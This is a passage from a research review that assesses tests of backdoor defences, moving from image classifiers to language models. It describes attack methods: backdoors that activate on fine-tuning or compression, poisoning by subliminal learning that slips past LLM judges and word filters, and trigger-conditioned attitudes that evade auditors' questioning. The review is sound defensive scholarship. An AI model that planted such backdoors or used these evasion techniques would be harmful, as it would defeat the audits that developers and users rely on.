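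The paper's main finding is that defences built for training a whole network perform badly when adapted to transfer learning. Most of this evidence concerns poisoned pictures in the new task, often with a clean encoder. One filter, activation clustering, caught 71.92 per cent of the BadNets poisons in CIFAR-10, but the attack success rate fell only from 92.21 to 76.02 per cent. Zhang and colleagues explain that such filters depend on poisons being separate from clean pictures in feature space, and that the two remain mixed when only the head is trained.

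Zhang and colleagues also tested two existing defences on poisoned encoders with clean data. One, channel-wise Lipschitz pruning, uses each channel's weights to calculate an upper limit on how much its output could change, then removes the channels with the highest limits. No threshold gave both a low ASR and high accuracy. To find out why, they measured how far the trigger shifted each channel's output. Channels with high limits tended to shift more in a classifier trained from scratch on BadNets data, but this relation largely disappeared in an encoder poisoned by DRUPE. The limits were therefore a poor guide to which of the encoder's channels carried the backdoor.

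The other defence, distillation, trains a fresh encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean pictures. Its success varied greatly with the later task. For encoders that DRUPE had poisoned, distillation on clean pre-training pictures cut the ASR from 98.10 to 0.17 per cent on German traffic signs, but only from 92.71 to 57.69 per cent on SVHN, a set of house-number photos. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor SVHN result to noisy pictures, many of which have extra digits at the edges.

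The paper's own defence, T-Core, did better. It uses trusted pictures from the new task to find the channels that help to classify them, and prunes the others. With the remaining channels frozen and a new head on top, the ASR was between 0.01 and 5.23 per cent in every test. However, T-Core was tested on the same task that supplied the data for selecting the channels. A head for a third task might give weight to a shift that the trigger causes in the remaining channels, even if that shift had no effect in the test.

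### When fine-tuning activates the attack

Unlike linear transfer, fine-tuning changes the extractor, and therefore $d(x)$. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that fine-tuning activates, although developers often expect fine-tuning to weaken a backdoor.

The attacker simulates several steps of fine-tuning on ImageNet and adjusts the starting weights and the trigger so that the backdoor works after those steps. The attacker also trains the published model to give nearly the same outputs as a clean one on ordinary pictures. In the main tests, the victim fine-tuned CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, on 16 pictures per class. The victim used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. Across five datasets, the ASR rose from 0.11–0.92 per cent before fine-tuning to 99.16–99.98 per cent afterwards.

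BadNets behaved in the opposite way. When the attacker planted it using only ImageNet, its ASR was above 91 per cent before fine-tuning on each of the five datasets. Afterwards, the ASR depended heavily on the new task, ranging from 4.49 per cent on the everyday objects in Caltech101 to 63.58 per cent on the scenes in SUN397. Because LoRA also changes the features, these scores cannot show whether the shift disappeared or only stopped affecting the answer.

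Li and colleagues present the attack as needing no knowledge of the later task, but they use the first class of each dataset as the target and do not explain how an attacker who knew nothing about the dataset could aim at that class. The method also does not guarantee the low ASR they measured before fine-tuning. The attacker compares the published model with a clean one only on pictures without the trigger, so the objective does not directly penalise a response to the trigger.

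The attack also worked with other kinds of fine-tuning. The ASR was 96.50 per cent when the victim trained all the weights, and at least 94.14 per cent with every method. But Li and colleagues did not try a frozen network with a new linear head. If the shift appears only after the extractor changes, the frozen-network test would give a low ASR even for a model that becomes dangerous once fine-tuned.

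### When compression activates the attack

Developers also alter finished models to make them smaller and faster. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits, and pruning sets some of them to zero. If $f_Q$ is the compressed extractor, the trigger's shift becomes $f_Q(x+\rho)-f_Q(x)$, which can be large even if the original shift was close to zero.

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests repairs against earlier attacks that exploit this. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a backdoor designed to activate when the model is pruned had an ASR of 0.40 per cent in the full model and 99.99 per cent after pruning removed half the weights. Accuracy fell from 90.93 to 81.74 per cent, far too little to explain the rise in ASR. For the quantisation attacks, the paper reports the ASR only after rounding to 8 bits.

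They applied each repair to the full model, then compressed it and measured the ASR:

| Repair | ASR after quantisation | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73% | 99.99% |
| Fine-Pruning | 84.00% | 83.01% |
| IAP, which uses adversarial perturbations | 99.43% | 6.84% |
| MNP, which prunes neurons by magnitude | 0.70% | 4.71% |
| EFRAP, designed for quantisation attacks | 0.60% | 99.38% |
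| Logit-Margin Repulsion, the paper's own method | 0.47% | 1.54% |

IAP and EFRAP each stopped one attack and had almost no effect on the other. Results can even differ between versions of the same attack. Reconstructive neuron pruning left an ASR of 0.54 per cent on the quantisation attack in the table, but 80.49 per cent on a variant that the attacker trained with a clean model's outputs as labels.

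Logit-Margin Repulsion has the best scores, but part of its repair is in the model's last layer. The method retrains the model to keep the backdoor class's score low on clean pictures from other classes, then deletes the last layer's connections to the most suspicious features. A developer who replaces the last layer loses those deletions. The retrained feature extractor may still offer some protection, but the scores in the table come from models that kept the repaired last layer. Yang and colleagues would need to train a new last layer on the retrained extractor to show how much protection remains.

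### When to run the test

An ASR measured before a model is reused is not a reliable measure of the backdoor risk afterwards. For BadNets on Caltech101, the earlier ASR greatly overstated the later risk. For Dormant Backdoor and the pruning attack, the ASR rose from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. Developers therefore have to test the model after the last change to its weights. A developer who fine-tunes a model and then quantises it should test the quantised version, because a low ASR measured between the two steps does not show the effect of rounding.

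A publisher can test the common later uses, such as a new head on frozen features, full fine-tuning, LoRA and 8-bit quantisation, but cannot anticipate them all. Each result needs to be compared with that of a clean network that has gone through the same change. Publishers who evaluated their defence against a known attack can run these tests because they have the trigger. Most later developers lack the trigger, so they cannot repeat the tests on their own version of the model.

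## Can a model that passes the usual test still hold the backdoor?

Defenders usually repair a suspect model by pruning neurons or fine-tuning it on a small set of clean pictures. Two studies from 2024 tested whether a repaired model with a low attack success rate (ASR) still contains the backdoor. One briefly retrained the repaired model on a few poisoned pictures. The other compared the repaired model's activations with those of the unrepaired model and searched for altered triggers that still activated the backdoor.

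### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, reasoned that a model that has truly lost a backdoor should resist relearning it as well as a clean model does. In their main CIFAR-10 test, they poisoned 5 per cent of the training set (2,500 pictures), trained a ResNet-18 on it, repaired the model and measured the ASR. They then fine-tuned the repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, 1 to 10 of them poisoned, and measured the ASR again.

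Besides BadNets, Min and colleagues used three other backdoors. Blended mixes a faint noise pattern into the whole picture, SSBA hides a different pattern in each picture, and LC is a clean-label attack. Of the five repairs, ANP prunes neurons, and FT-SAM and FST are forms of fine-tuning on clean pictures. I-BAU trains the model to resist adversarial perturbations, and BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to classify pictures correctly despite it. Min and colleagues also added an ideal repair, exact purification, in which the defender has the real trigger and fine-tunes the model on triggered pictures with correct labels.

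The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after retuning, averaged over three runs. The column headings show how many poisoned pictures the retuning set contained.

| Repair | BadNets (5) | Blended (1) | SSBA (10) | LC (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
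| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.8 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| Clean model, no repair | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |

All five practical repairs passed the usual test, with an ASR below 6 per cent on every attack. After retuning, 14 of their 20 ASR scores were above 90 per cent. Clean accuracy stayed between 91 and 95 per cent throughout.

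Some repaired models regained little of the backdoor, although Min and colleagues write that all of them recover it quickly. On a ResNet-50, I-BAU's score for BadNets rose from 1.23 to only 17.94 per cent. When the attacker had poisoned 1 per cent of the training set, ANP's score for Blended rose from 0.29 to 0.82 per cent, less than the 2.77 per cent that a clean model reached after the same retuning.

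### Why so few poisons can be enough

The gradient formula for a linear head suggests one reason for the fast relapse. Suppose the trigger still shifts every picture's features by $d$ after the repair, but the head no longer turns that shift into the attacker's label $t$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ on a poisoned picture $x$ adds $\eta(1-p_t)(f(x)+d)$ to the head's weights for class $t$. For any other picture, the step therefore increases the effect of the trigger on that class's score by

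$$\eta\,(1-p_t)\,\big(\|d\|_2^2+d\cdot f(x)\big).$$

If the shift is roughly perpendicular to the features of ordinary pictures, the second term is small and the increase grows with the square of the shift's length. A repaired model whose shift is five times as long as a clean model's would then learn as much from one poisoned example as the clean model does from 25. A repair that disconnects the trigger from the answer but leaves the extractor's response in place would be easy to undo. This explanation is partial, because fine-tuning can also change the features.

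The formula also shows why the test needs a clean model for comparison. Any network's features shift a little when a patch appears, so enough poisoned examples can teach any network a backdoor. Min and colleagues say in their main text that a clean model cannot learn a backdoor from the retuning set. In the appendix, however, they say they kept the number of poisoned pictures small because using ten BadNets pictures instead of five would greatly increase a clean model's ASR. Even so, a single Blended picture raised the clean model's ASR from 0.90 to 8.12 per cent.

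An evaluator could therefore learn more by measuring how many poisons the repaired and clean models each need to reach, say, an ASR of 50 per cent. The gap is already very large at the numbers of poisons Min and colleagues chose. For BadNets, the repaired model reaches an ASR of 100 per cent and the clean model 0.20 per cent. This is good evidence that the repaired weights retain something from the poisoned training that makes the trigger easy to relearn.

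Min and colleagues' test gives weaker evidence of danger in ordinary use. An attacker who can fine-tune the model on poisoned pictures hardly needs an old backdoor, since a few more pictures would plant a new one. Dormant Backdoor showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can also activate a backdoor, but Min and colleagues always include poison in the fine-tuning data.

Exact purification is a less useful control than the clean model. It trains the model to label triggered pictures correctly, which is the opposite of what retuning teaches, so the model may resist relapse because of that training and not because the backdoor is gone. The result does show that a model can resist relapse after being backdoored and fine-tuned.

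### The path back to the backdoored model

Min and colleagues explain the relapse by how far each repair moves the weights. They mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $\theta_A$, with those of the repaired model, $\theta_D$, in different proportions:

$$\theta(u)=(1-u)\,\theta_A+u\,\theta_D,\qquad 0\le u\le 1,$$

and measured the ASR of each mixture. For the usual repairs, the ASR had climbed above 20 per cent by the time a little over half of the mixture came from the backdoored model. With exact purification, it was still at or below 2 per cent at that point, and it stayed low until the backdoored model contributed more than 80 per cent. On this account, the usual repairs stop as soon as the trigger fails, while the weights are still close enough to the backdoored model for a little retuning to bring them back.

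Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to push the repaired model further away. At each step it takes the current weights $\theta$ and computes a temporary model slightly closer to the backdoored one:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta+s\,\frac{\theta_A-\theta}{\|\theta_A-\theta\|_2},$$

where $s$ sets the distance. PAM computes the gradient at $\tilde\theta$ but applies it to $\theta$. The temporary model responds more strongly to the trigger, so its gradient still has an error to correct after the current model has stopped giving the attacker's answer. PAM trains on clean pictures and on pictures with triggers that BTI-DBF has reconstructed.

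In the main CIFAR-10 test, PAM's average ASR rose only from 2.24 to 4.55 per cent after retuning. On TinyImageNet it reached 7.48 per cent. Increasing the distance reduced the relapse, as the explanation predicts. For Blended, the ASR after retuning was 33.29 per cent at $s=0.1$, 2.69 per cent at $s=0.5$ and 0.30 per cent at $s=0.9$. The greater distance lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

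The benefit of a larger $s$ seems to depend on the direction in which the weights are disturbed during training. To test this, Min and colleagues combined BTI-DBF with sharpness-aware training, which also computes gradients at disturbed weights but does not aim the disturbance at the backdoored model. The ASR still returned to between 92 and 100 per cent.

PAM's good scores depended on some tuning of $s$. Min and colleagues used $s=0.5$ for Blended and SSBA and $s=0.9$ for BadNets and LC on CIFAR-10, but a defender would not know which attack to tune for. Min and colleagues suggest choosing $s$ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold, such as 92 per cent.

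### Later repairs and a retest of PAM

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) also uses paths between models. Its repair relies on the fact that reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, does not change a network's outputs. The paper gives a theoretical guarantee that the repair can raise an upper bound on the model's loss on poisoned pictures. A higher bound allows the model to forget the attacker's label but does not prove that it does, because the loss may still be far below the bound.

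PAM did much worse when Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran the retuning test on ten attacks. These are their average ASRs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Repair | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 25.49% | 68.33% |
| ANP | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| RNP, reconstructive neuron pruning | 27.22% | 52.98% |
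| SAU, which trains on adversarial examples | 10.83% | 77.73% |
| PAM | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| BI-BAU, the paper's own method | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| Ideal repair with real triggers | 0.44% | 10.04% |

Some of PAM's decline comes from harder attacks. It relapsed to 82.50 per cent on Refool and 72.66 per cent on Narcissus, neither of which Min and colleagues had tested. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute such failures to overlap between the backdoor's features and those the model uses for ordinary pictures, so a repair cannot easily remove the backdoor's features without damaging the others. But PAM also relapsed to 58.10 per cent on BadNets, compared with 3.90 per cent in the original study on the same architecture and dataset. Differences in the retuning set or in PAM's settings could explain the gap.

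The ideal repair also relapsed, from 2.60 to 70.80 per cent on Refool. Either training on the real trigger left much of the backdoor in place, or the retuning set was enough to teach Refool to any network. According to the paper's introduction, clean models strongly resist retuning, but the main results table has no row for a clean model, so readers can't tell from it which explanation is right.

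BI-BAU searches for perturbations that affect the backdoored model as a trigger would but leave the picture's ordinary content recognisable, then trains the model to classify the perturbed pictures correctly. Average clean accuracy fell from 90.32 to 84.18 per cent. The version in the table doesn't need to be given the attacker's class. On a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, its ASR for BadNets rose from 3.30 to 54.98 per cent after retuning, whereas a version that is given the class ended at 0.76 per cent.

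Zhu, Wei and colleagues define complete removal as matching a clean model's outputs on both clean and triggered pictures. This is stricter than requiring a low ASR, because it covers the whole output and not just the attacker's label. However, two models can give the same outputs on those pictures and still relearn the backdoor at different speeds. The retuning test measures this difference in speed, which their definition leaves out.

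### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured activations directly, whereas a retuning test changes the model to find out what it contains. Their backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) compares the backdoored model $A$, the repaired model $D$ and a clean model $C$.

They first find the neurons in each layer of $A$ that respond most to the trigger. They then feed the poisoned pictures to all three models and record the activations of those neurons. To compare two models, they use centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is high when both models respond alike to the same pairs of pictures and equals 1 when their activations are identical. If $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ is the similarity between $D$ and $A$ in layer $l$, and $N$ is the number of layers, then

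$$\mathrm{BEC}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}.$$

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.4 in the clean model and 0.7 in the repaired model, that layer contributes $(0.7-0.4)/(1-0.4)=0.5$. Zhu, Liang and Wu give the range as 0 to 1, but the coefficient would be negative for a repaired model that resembles the backdoored one less than the clean model does. Zhu, Wei and colleagues also note this problem.

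The BEC stayed high for many models with an ASR close to zero. It was especially high for FST and lower for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that FST mainly interrupts the backdoor by resetting the last layers, while the other three work more like adversarial training. If so, FST would offer little protection to a developer who keeps the extractor and trains a new head.

A high BEC can also have a harmless cause. The repaired model starts as a copy of the backdoored model and usually changes only a little, whereas the clean model is trained separately. The repaired and backdoored models may therefore respond alike for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. An evaluator could check this by computing the coefficient on the same pictures without the trigger, or on neurons that hardly respond to the trigger. If it is just as high there, it mainly reflects the shared weights. The evaluator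 could also compute it for an exactly purified model to see how high it can be when the backdoor does not return.

Zhu, Liang and Wu report that the BEC usually correlates strongly with the success of altered triggers. But they tested only six repairs on image classifiers, so they calculated the correlation for each attack from very few points. The correlation can also validate the BEC only if success with an altered trigger is itself evidence of a surviving backdoor.

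### Altered triggers and the clean model

To test for re-activation, Zhu, Liang and Wu kept the repaired model's weights fixed and searched for a single small change to the original trigger that would make it work again on all pictures. They used nine attacks and eight repairs across image classifiers and CLIP.

They tested white-box access, black-box access (the attacker submits pictures and reads the scores) and transfer (the attacker prepares the change on models repaired by three other methods). The next table shows the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. NC is Neural Cleanse, and NAD repairs the model by distillation.

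| Repair | Original trigger | Altered, white-box | Altered, black-box | Altered, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% | 99.16% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% | 99.51% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% | 85.18% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% | – |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% | 80.55% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% | 70.33% |
| Clean model | – | 85.00% | 56.98% | – |

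The table omits the transfer result for FT-SAM because all seven published scores are identical to I-BAU's white-box scores, which is probably a copying error. The other transfer results are not directly comparable with the white-box ones, because the attacker had five times as many poisoned pictures and a different limit on the size of the change.

The table's last row weakens the evidence that the backdoors survived. The white-box change raised the ASR by 76.94 points on average, but the same kind of change reached 85 per cent on a clean model, which had no backdoor to re-activate. The white-box and black-box tests could change each pixel by up to 0.05 of the colour range, or about 13/255, which is evidently enough to fool many ordinary networks.

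Only I-BAU, FT-SAM, SAU and FST came close to passing the usual test. Their average attack success rate was 92.2 per cent in the white-box test, 7 points above the clean model's, and 58.5 per cent in the black-box test, 1.5 points above. I-BAU scored slightly below the clean model in the white-box test, as did SAU and FST in the black-box test. So for these CIFAR-10 models, most of the attack's success could come from the perturbation alone.

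The gap was wider in other settings. These figures average over all the attacks and repairs in each one:

| Network and dataset | White-box: clean, repaired | Black-box: clean, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00%, 93.92% | 56.98%, 59.93% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 39.76%, 71.04% | 14.02%, 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, German traffic signs | 53.33%, 67.14% | 50.87%, 61.81% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80%, 85.15% | 43.60%, 51.04% |

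The TinyImageNet results are the best evidence of surviving backdoors, with gaps of 31 and 27 points. But these averages may include models whose original trigger still worked after the repair, as it often did with NC and NAD on CIFAR-10. Evaluators should therefore report the gap separately for models that passed the usual test.

A smaller limit on the change might separate the models better, just as a small number of poisons does in the retuning test. The evaluator could lower the limit until the search fails on the clean model, then test the repaired model at that limit. As another control, the evaluator could start the search from a pattern the attacker never used. If that search succeeded as often as one from the real trigger, the model's earlier exposure to the trigger would not explain the result.

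On CLIP, the altered triggers raised the average ASR for one repair, CleanCLIP, from 26.84 per cent to 80.46 per cent with white-box access and to 70.19 per cent in the transfer test. The comparison with clean models covers only white-box and black-box tests on image classifiers, so it is unclear how much of the success on CLIP, or in any of the transfer tests, depended on a surviving backdoor.

Min and colleagues ran a related test with a separate perturbation for each picture, designed to make the repaired model behave like its retuned version. The perturbations raised the average ASR on triggered pictures by 66.13 points but had little effect on clean models. The control was not independent, although the result looks cleaner than that of Zhu, Liang and Wu. Min and colleagues' first version also fooled the clean model, so they changed the search to penalise perturbations that fool an exactly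 purified model, which they used in place of a clean one.

The result does show that some perturbations fool repaired models but not clean ones. An evaluator could test whether a backdoor is responsible by also searching for perturbations that fool the clean model but not the repaired one. If those were just as easy to find, the original result might only reflect ordinary differences between two networks.

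Min and colleagues call this attack query-based, but it requires the repaired model's weights, because the search uses the outputs of a retuned copy made from them. When they tested perturbations on models repaired by methods other than the one used in the search, the average ASR was 32.1 per cent. That figure is a better guide to what an attacker without the weights might achieve.

### A clean model with the same repair

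Both 2024 studies used a clean model that had not gone through the repair as the control. Pruning or fine-tuning might itself make a network easier to retrain or fool, so the control should be a clean model that has had the same repair, as in the frozen-network test.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) use such a model, which they call a never-poisoned twin, to measure how much a repair lowers accuracy. They train the twin with the same settings and random seed as the victim, but with the original pictures in place of the poisoned ones, then apply the same repair. In their BadNets tests, I-BAU lowered the twin's accuracy by 5.70 points, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by only 0.13 points.

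Matching the training settings mattered. In BackdoorBench, a widely used toolkit for backdoor experiments, the default settings for the WaNet attack never lower the learning rate. Three fine-tuning and pruning repairs raised the accuracy of clean twins trained this way by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues switched to the toolkit's usual schedule, the same repairs lowered accuracy by 0.78 points.

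Xu and colleagues also found that a twin's training data must contain almost no poisoned pictures. BackdoorBench does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so most of their twins had up to ten poisoned pictures in their training data. For Blended, ten were enough to raise the ASR to between 11 and 16 per cent, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for a model trained without the trigger. They rejected those twins as controls.

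They did not measure surviving backdoors, but an evaluator could run the retuning or altered-trigger test on the same kind of twin. If the backdoor behaviour appeared much faster in the repaired victim than in its repaired twin, the repair alone could not explain the difference.

### Who can run these tests

Like the tests on reused models, these tests need the original trigger or poisoned examples, which a defender with a downloaded model usually lacks. The BEC also needs a comparable clean model, and a defender who had one could use it instead of the suspect model.

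A reconstructed trigger is an imperfect substitute for the real one. When Min and colleagues retuned models repaired with BTI-DBF's reconstructions on real poisoned examples, the backdoor returned, so the reconstructions had missed something important. If the backdoor doesn't return after retuning on a reconstructed trigger, it may be gone or the reconstruction may be wrong.

A defender can also plant a known backdoor in a similar model, apply the same repair and test the repaired model. This would show how well the repair handles that backdoor, but the suspect model may contain one that is harder to remove. If the defender later finds some of the real poisoned pictures, they can use them to test the suspect model directly. They can also correct the labels on those pictures and use them for exact purification, which resisted relapse better than the practical repairs in most of these tests.

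## Do the tests carry over to language models?

The tests described so far mostly score networks that choose one label from a fixed list. A language model writes free-form text, so an evaluator has to decide which texts count as the attacker's answer. Sometimes this is easy. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that normally corrects a user's wrong guess at a country's capital, but agrees with the guess when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the model accepts the wrong guess. Scoring is harder when the attacker plants an attitude, such as fondness for a politician, because the model can express it in many ways and may do so without any trigger.

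Developers also reuse language models differently. They usually fine-tune the model, often with LoRA, and still use it to generate text. They seldom freeze the network and train a new classification head, so the closest counterpart to a linear-transfer test of a dataset is to fine-tune a different language model on the defended data. To test a defended model, an evaluator can train a linear classifier on its internal activations, or use full access to the weights to search for triggers and switch off parts of the network.

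### Training other models on the same data

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on poisoned data before and after applying a range of defences. Their attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through apparently unrelated text. For example, a "teacher" model prompted to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those lists comes to favour owls too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) finds that traits also pass through ordinary sentences, but cautions that most of the evidence concerns teachers and students built on the same model.

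Draganov and colleagues took their prompts from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and had a teacher model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, write new answers. They instructed the teacher to love a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to use as few words as possible. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns linked to the target. GPT-5.1-mini, which had a description of the attack, rated each remaining answer three times for signs of the sentiment, and the researchers dropped any answer with a rating above zero. The rest look like ordinary short answers, such as one from the pro-UK data that converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

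The main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. The ASR is the share of about 50 questions, such as "Name your favorite president", that the student answers with the target. With data from the Gemma teacher, the mean ASR over the 16 combinations of student and target was 50.7 per cent. Students trained on answers Gemma gave without the sentiment instruction averaged 0.25 per cent. The paper reports a mean of 51 per cent across both teachers, but its detailed results give 44 per cent, because the GPT-4.1 data worked less well.

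The ASR varied widely between student models. In a further test with 20,000 pro-Reagan examples, it was 96 per cent in Qwen3-14B, 74 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 6 per cent in Gemma-4-12B. An evaluator who had trained only Gemma-4 might have judged the data almost harmless. Single runs are also unreliable. OLMo-2 named Stalin in 2 per cent of its answers after training on the full pro-Stalin data, but in 35 per cent after training on the same data with a random tenth removed. Such tests therefore need several student models and repeated runs.

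### Defences that know the attack

The basic defences assume the defender suspects poisoning but does not know the method or the target. A word filter removes answers containing words that are unusually frequent compared with ordinary Alpaca data. A judge, GPT-5.1-mini, reads up to 1,000 answers, lists suspicious themes and removes every answer that fits them.

The "oracle" versions use full knowledge of the attack. The word filter compares the poisoned answers with clean ones that the researchers generated in the same way, so the poison is the only intended difference. The judge receives the target, the method and examples of what to look for. Draganov and colleagues also had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer. The table shows the results for data from the Gemma teacher, with the ASR averaged over the four students and four targets.

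| Defence | Share of answers removed | Mean ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.7% |
| Random removal | 10% | 55.7% |
| Basic word filter | 4.1–5.1% | 51.6% |
| Oracle word filter | 4.3–5.4% | 52.8% |
| Basic judge | 0.1–1.2% | 53.3% |
| Oracle judge | 1.4–5.8% | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing | none removed, all rewritten | 35.9% |

Every answer in these datasets came from a teacher with the sentiment instruction, so the share removed is also the detection rate. The basic judge removed 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset, more than it removed from any poisoned one. Differences of a few points in the ASR mean little, because deleting answers at random appeared to raise it by 5 points. Only paraphrasing clearly lowered the ASR, to roughly two-thirds of its original value.

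White-box tests of image models mostly give extra knowledge to the attacker or the evaluator, whereas an oracle test gives it to the defender. A basic filter may fail only because it had no description of what to look for, and the oracle versions rule out that explanation. As a check, Draganov and colleagues gave an oracle judge descriptions of two other covert attacks, and it removed all 1,035 poisoned examples of each without removing any clean ones. However, that check used GPT-5, while the main tests used GPT-5.1-mini.

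A description of how an attack works may also not be enough to identify each poisoned answer. The oracle judge was at a particular disadvantage because the attacker had already used the same model, with a similar description, to delete every answer it flagged as suspicious, so a second pass was likely to find little. The result is good evidence that this judge fails against an attacker who has access to it, but weaker evidence about a judge the attacker cannot access.

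A classifier trained on real examples of the poison did better in one case. Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to sort answers into clean ones and four kinds of poison. It was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. After it filtered the data, GPT-4.1 Mini's ASR fell from 65 per cent to zero for Stalin, the target whose poison the classifier recognised best, but was 34 per cent for Catholicism, 56 per cent for Reagan and 36 per cent for the UK. Filtering may work when the defender can recognise the poison, but the filtered datasets were much smaller than the originals, and the paper has no control using random subsets of the same size. A real defender would also have to know the target to train such a classifier. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that several methods for tracing subliminal signals also depend on knowing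 the trait in advance.

Four defences that look for unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text left GPT-4.1 Mini with ASRs of 30 to 82 per cent. They include activation clustering, which is meant to separate a poisoned minority from a clean majority. These datasets had no clean majority, so the test was hard for such methods. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the attack weakened as the poisoned share fell. Using 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 was about as effective as using 4,000 out of 10,000. Adding clean answers could therefore help a defender who has enough trusted data.

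The attack can also be made to depend on a trigger. Draganov and colleagues instructed the teacher to be pro-Reagan when rewriting the prompts and pro-Catholic when writing the answers. Students trained on the result named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, even after the oracle judge or paraphrasing had been applied to the data. These students were harder to detect by questioning. Auditors asked models about their favourite things and loyalties, and a GPT-5 judge flagged a problem every time for models with the ordinary pro-Reagan attack, compared with 30 per cent of the time for a clean model. It flagged the triggered version between 0 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the student, compared with 10 per cent for the clean model.

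### What to count as success

A narrow score can miss even a simple attitude. After training on pro-Stalin data, GPT-4.1 named Stalin in 16 per cent of its answers, but it named at least one of Stalin, Lenin, Putin or Khrushchev in 47 per cent.

Matching a fixed sentence can mislead even more. In a 2026 experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the phrase "Current Year: 2024" made the models reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" to any request. One repair switched off the attention heads (the parts of the network that pass information between words) that contributed most to the backdoor. With 32 heads off, the exact sentence appeared in 65 per cent of Llama-2's answers to 256 new triggered prompts, so the repair seemed to remove about a third of the backdoor. But 58 of the other answers contained a variation such as "We are sorry". Counting every refusal gave an ASR of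 about 99 per cent.

The experiment replaced exact matching with a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which sorted answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. A behavioural attack success rate then compares the share of good answers after the repair with the share expected from the model without the trigger:

$$\mathrm{BASR}=1-\frac{g_{\text{repaired}}}{g_{\text{expected}}}.$$

A second repair built a "backdoor vector" from the average activations of the same heads and subtracted it from one layer of the network. In Llama-2, at most 30.47 per cent of triggered prompts then got a good answer, compared with an expected 65.63 per cent, which gives a BASR of 53.6 per cent. By this measure the repair removed 46 per cent of the backdoor's effect, against 95 per cent by exact matching. For Qwen2.5 the figures were 28 and 75 per cent.

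The two scores also gave different best layers for subtracting the vector. Layer 20 of Llama-2 scored best on exact matching, but 69.5 per cent of the answers there were the almost identical "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting the vector at layer 11 instead gave about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals. The judge was reasonably reliable, agreeing with a person on 91.4 per cent of 280 answers, and a review of the disagreements put its accuracy at 95.4 per cent.

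A high BASR can mean that the backdoor survived or that the repair damaged the model generally. A repair that made every answer bad would score 100 per cent even if the trigger no longer had any effect. Evaluators therefore also need to score the repaired model's answers to ordinary prompts. In this experiment, switching off heads began to harm ordinary answers before, or as soon as, it began to suppress the backdoor. The researcher cautions that this trade-off may not hold for larger or more capable models.

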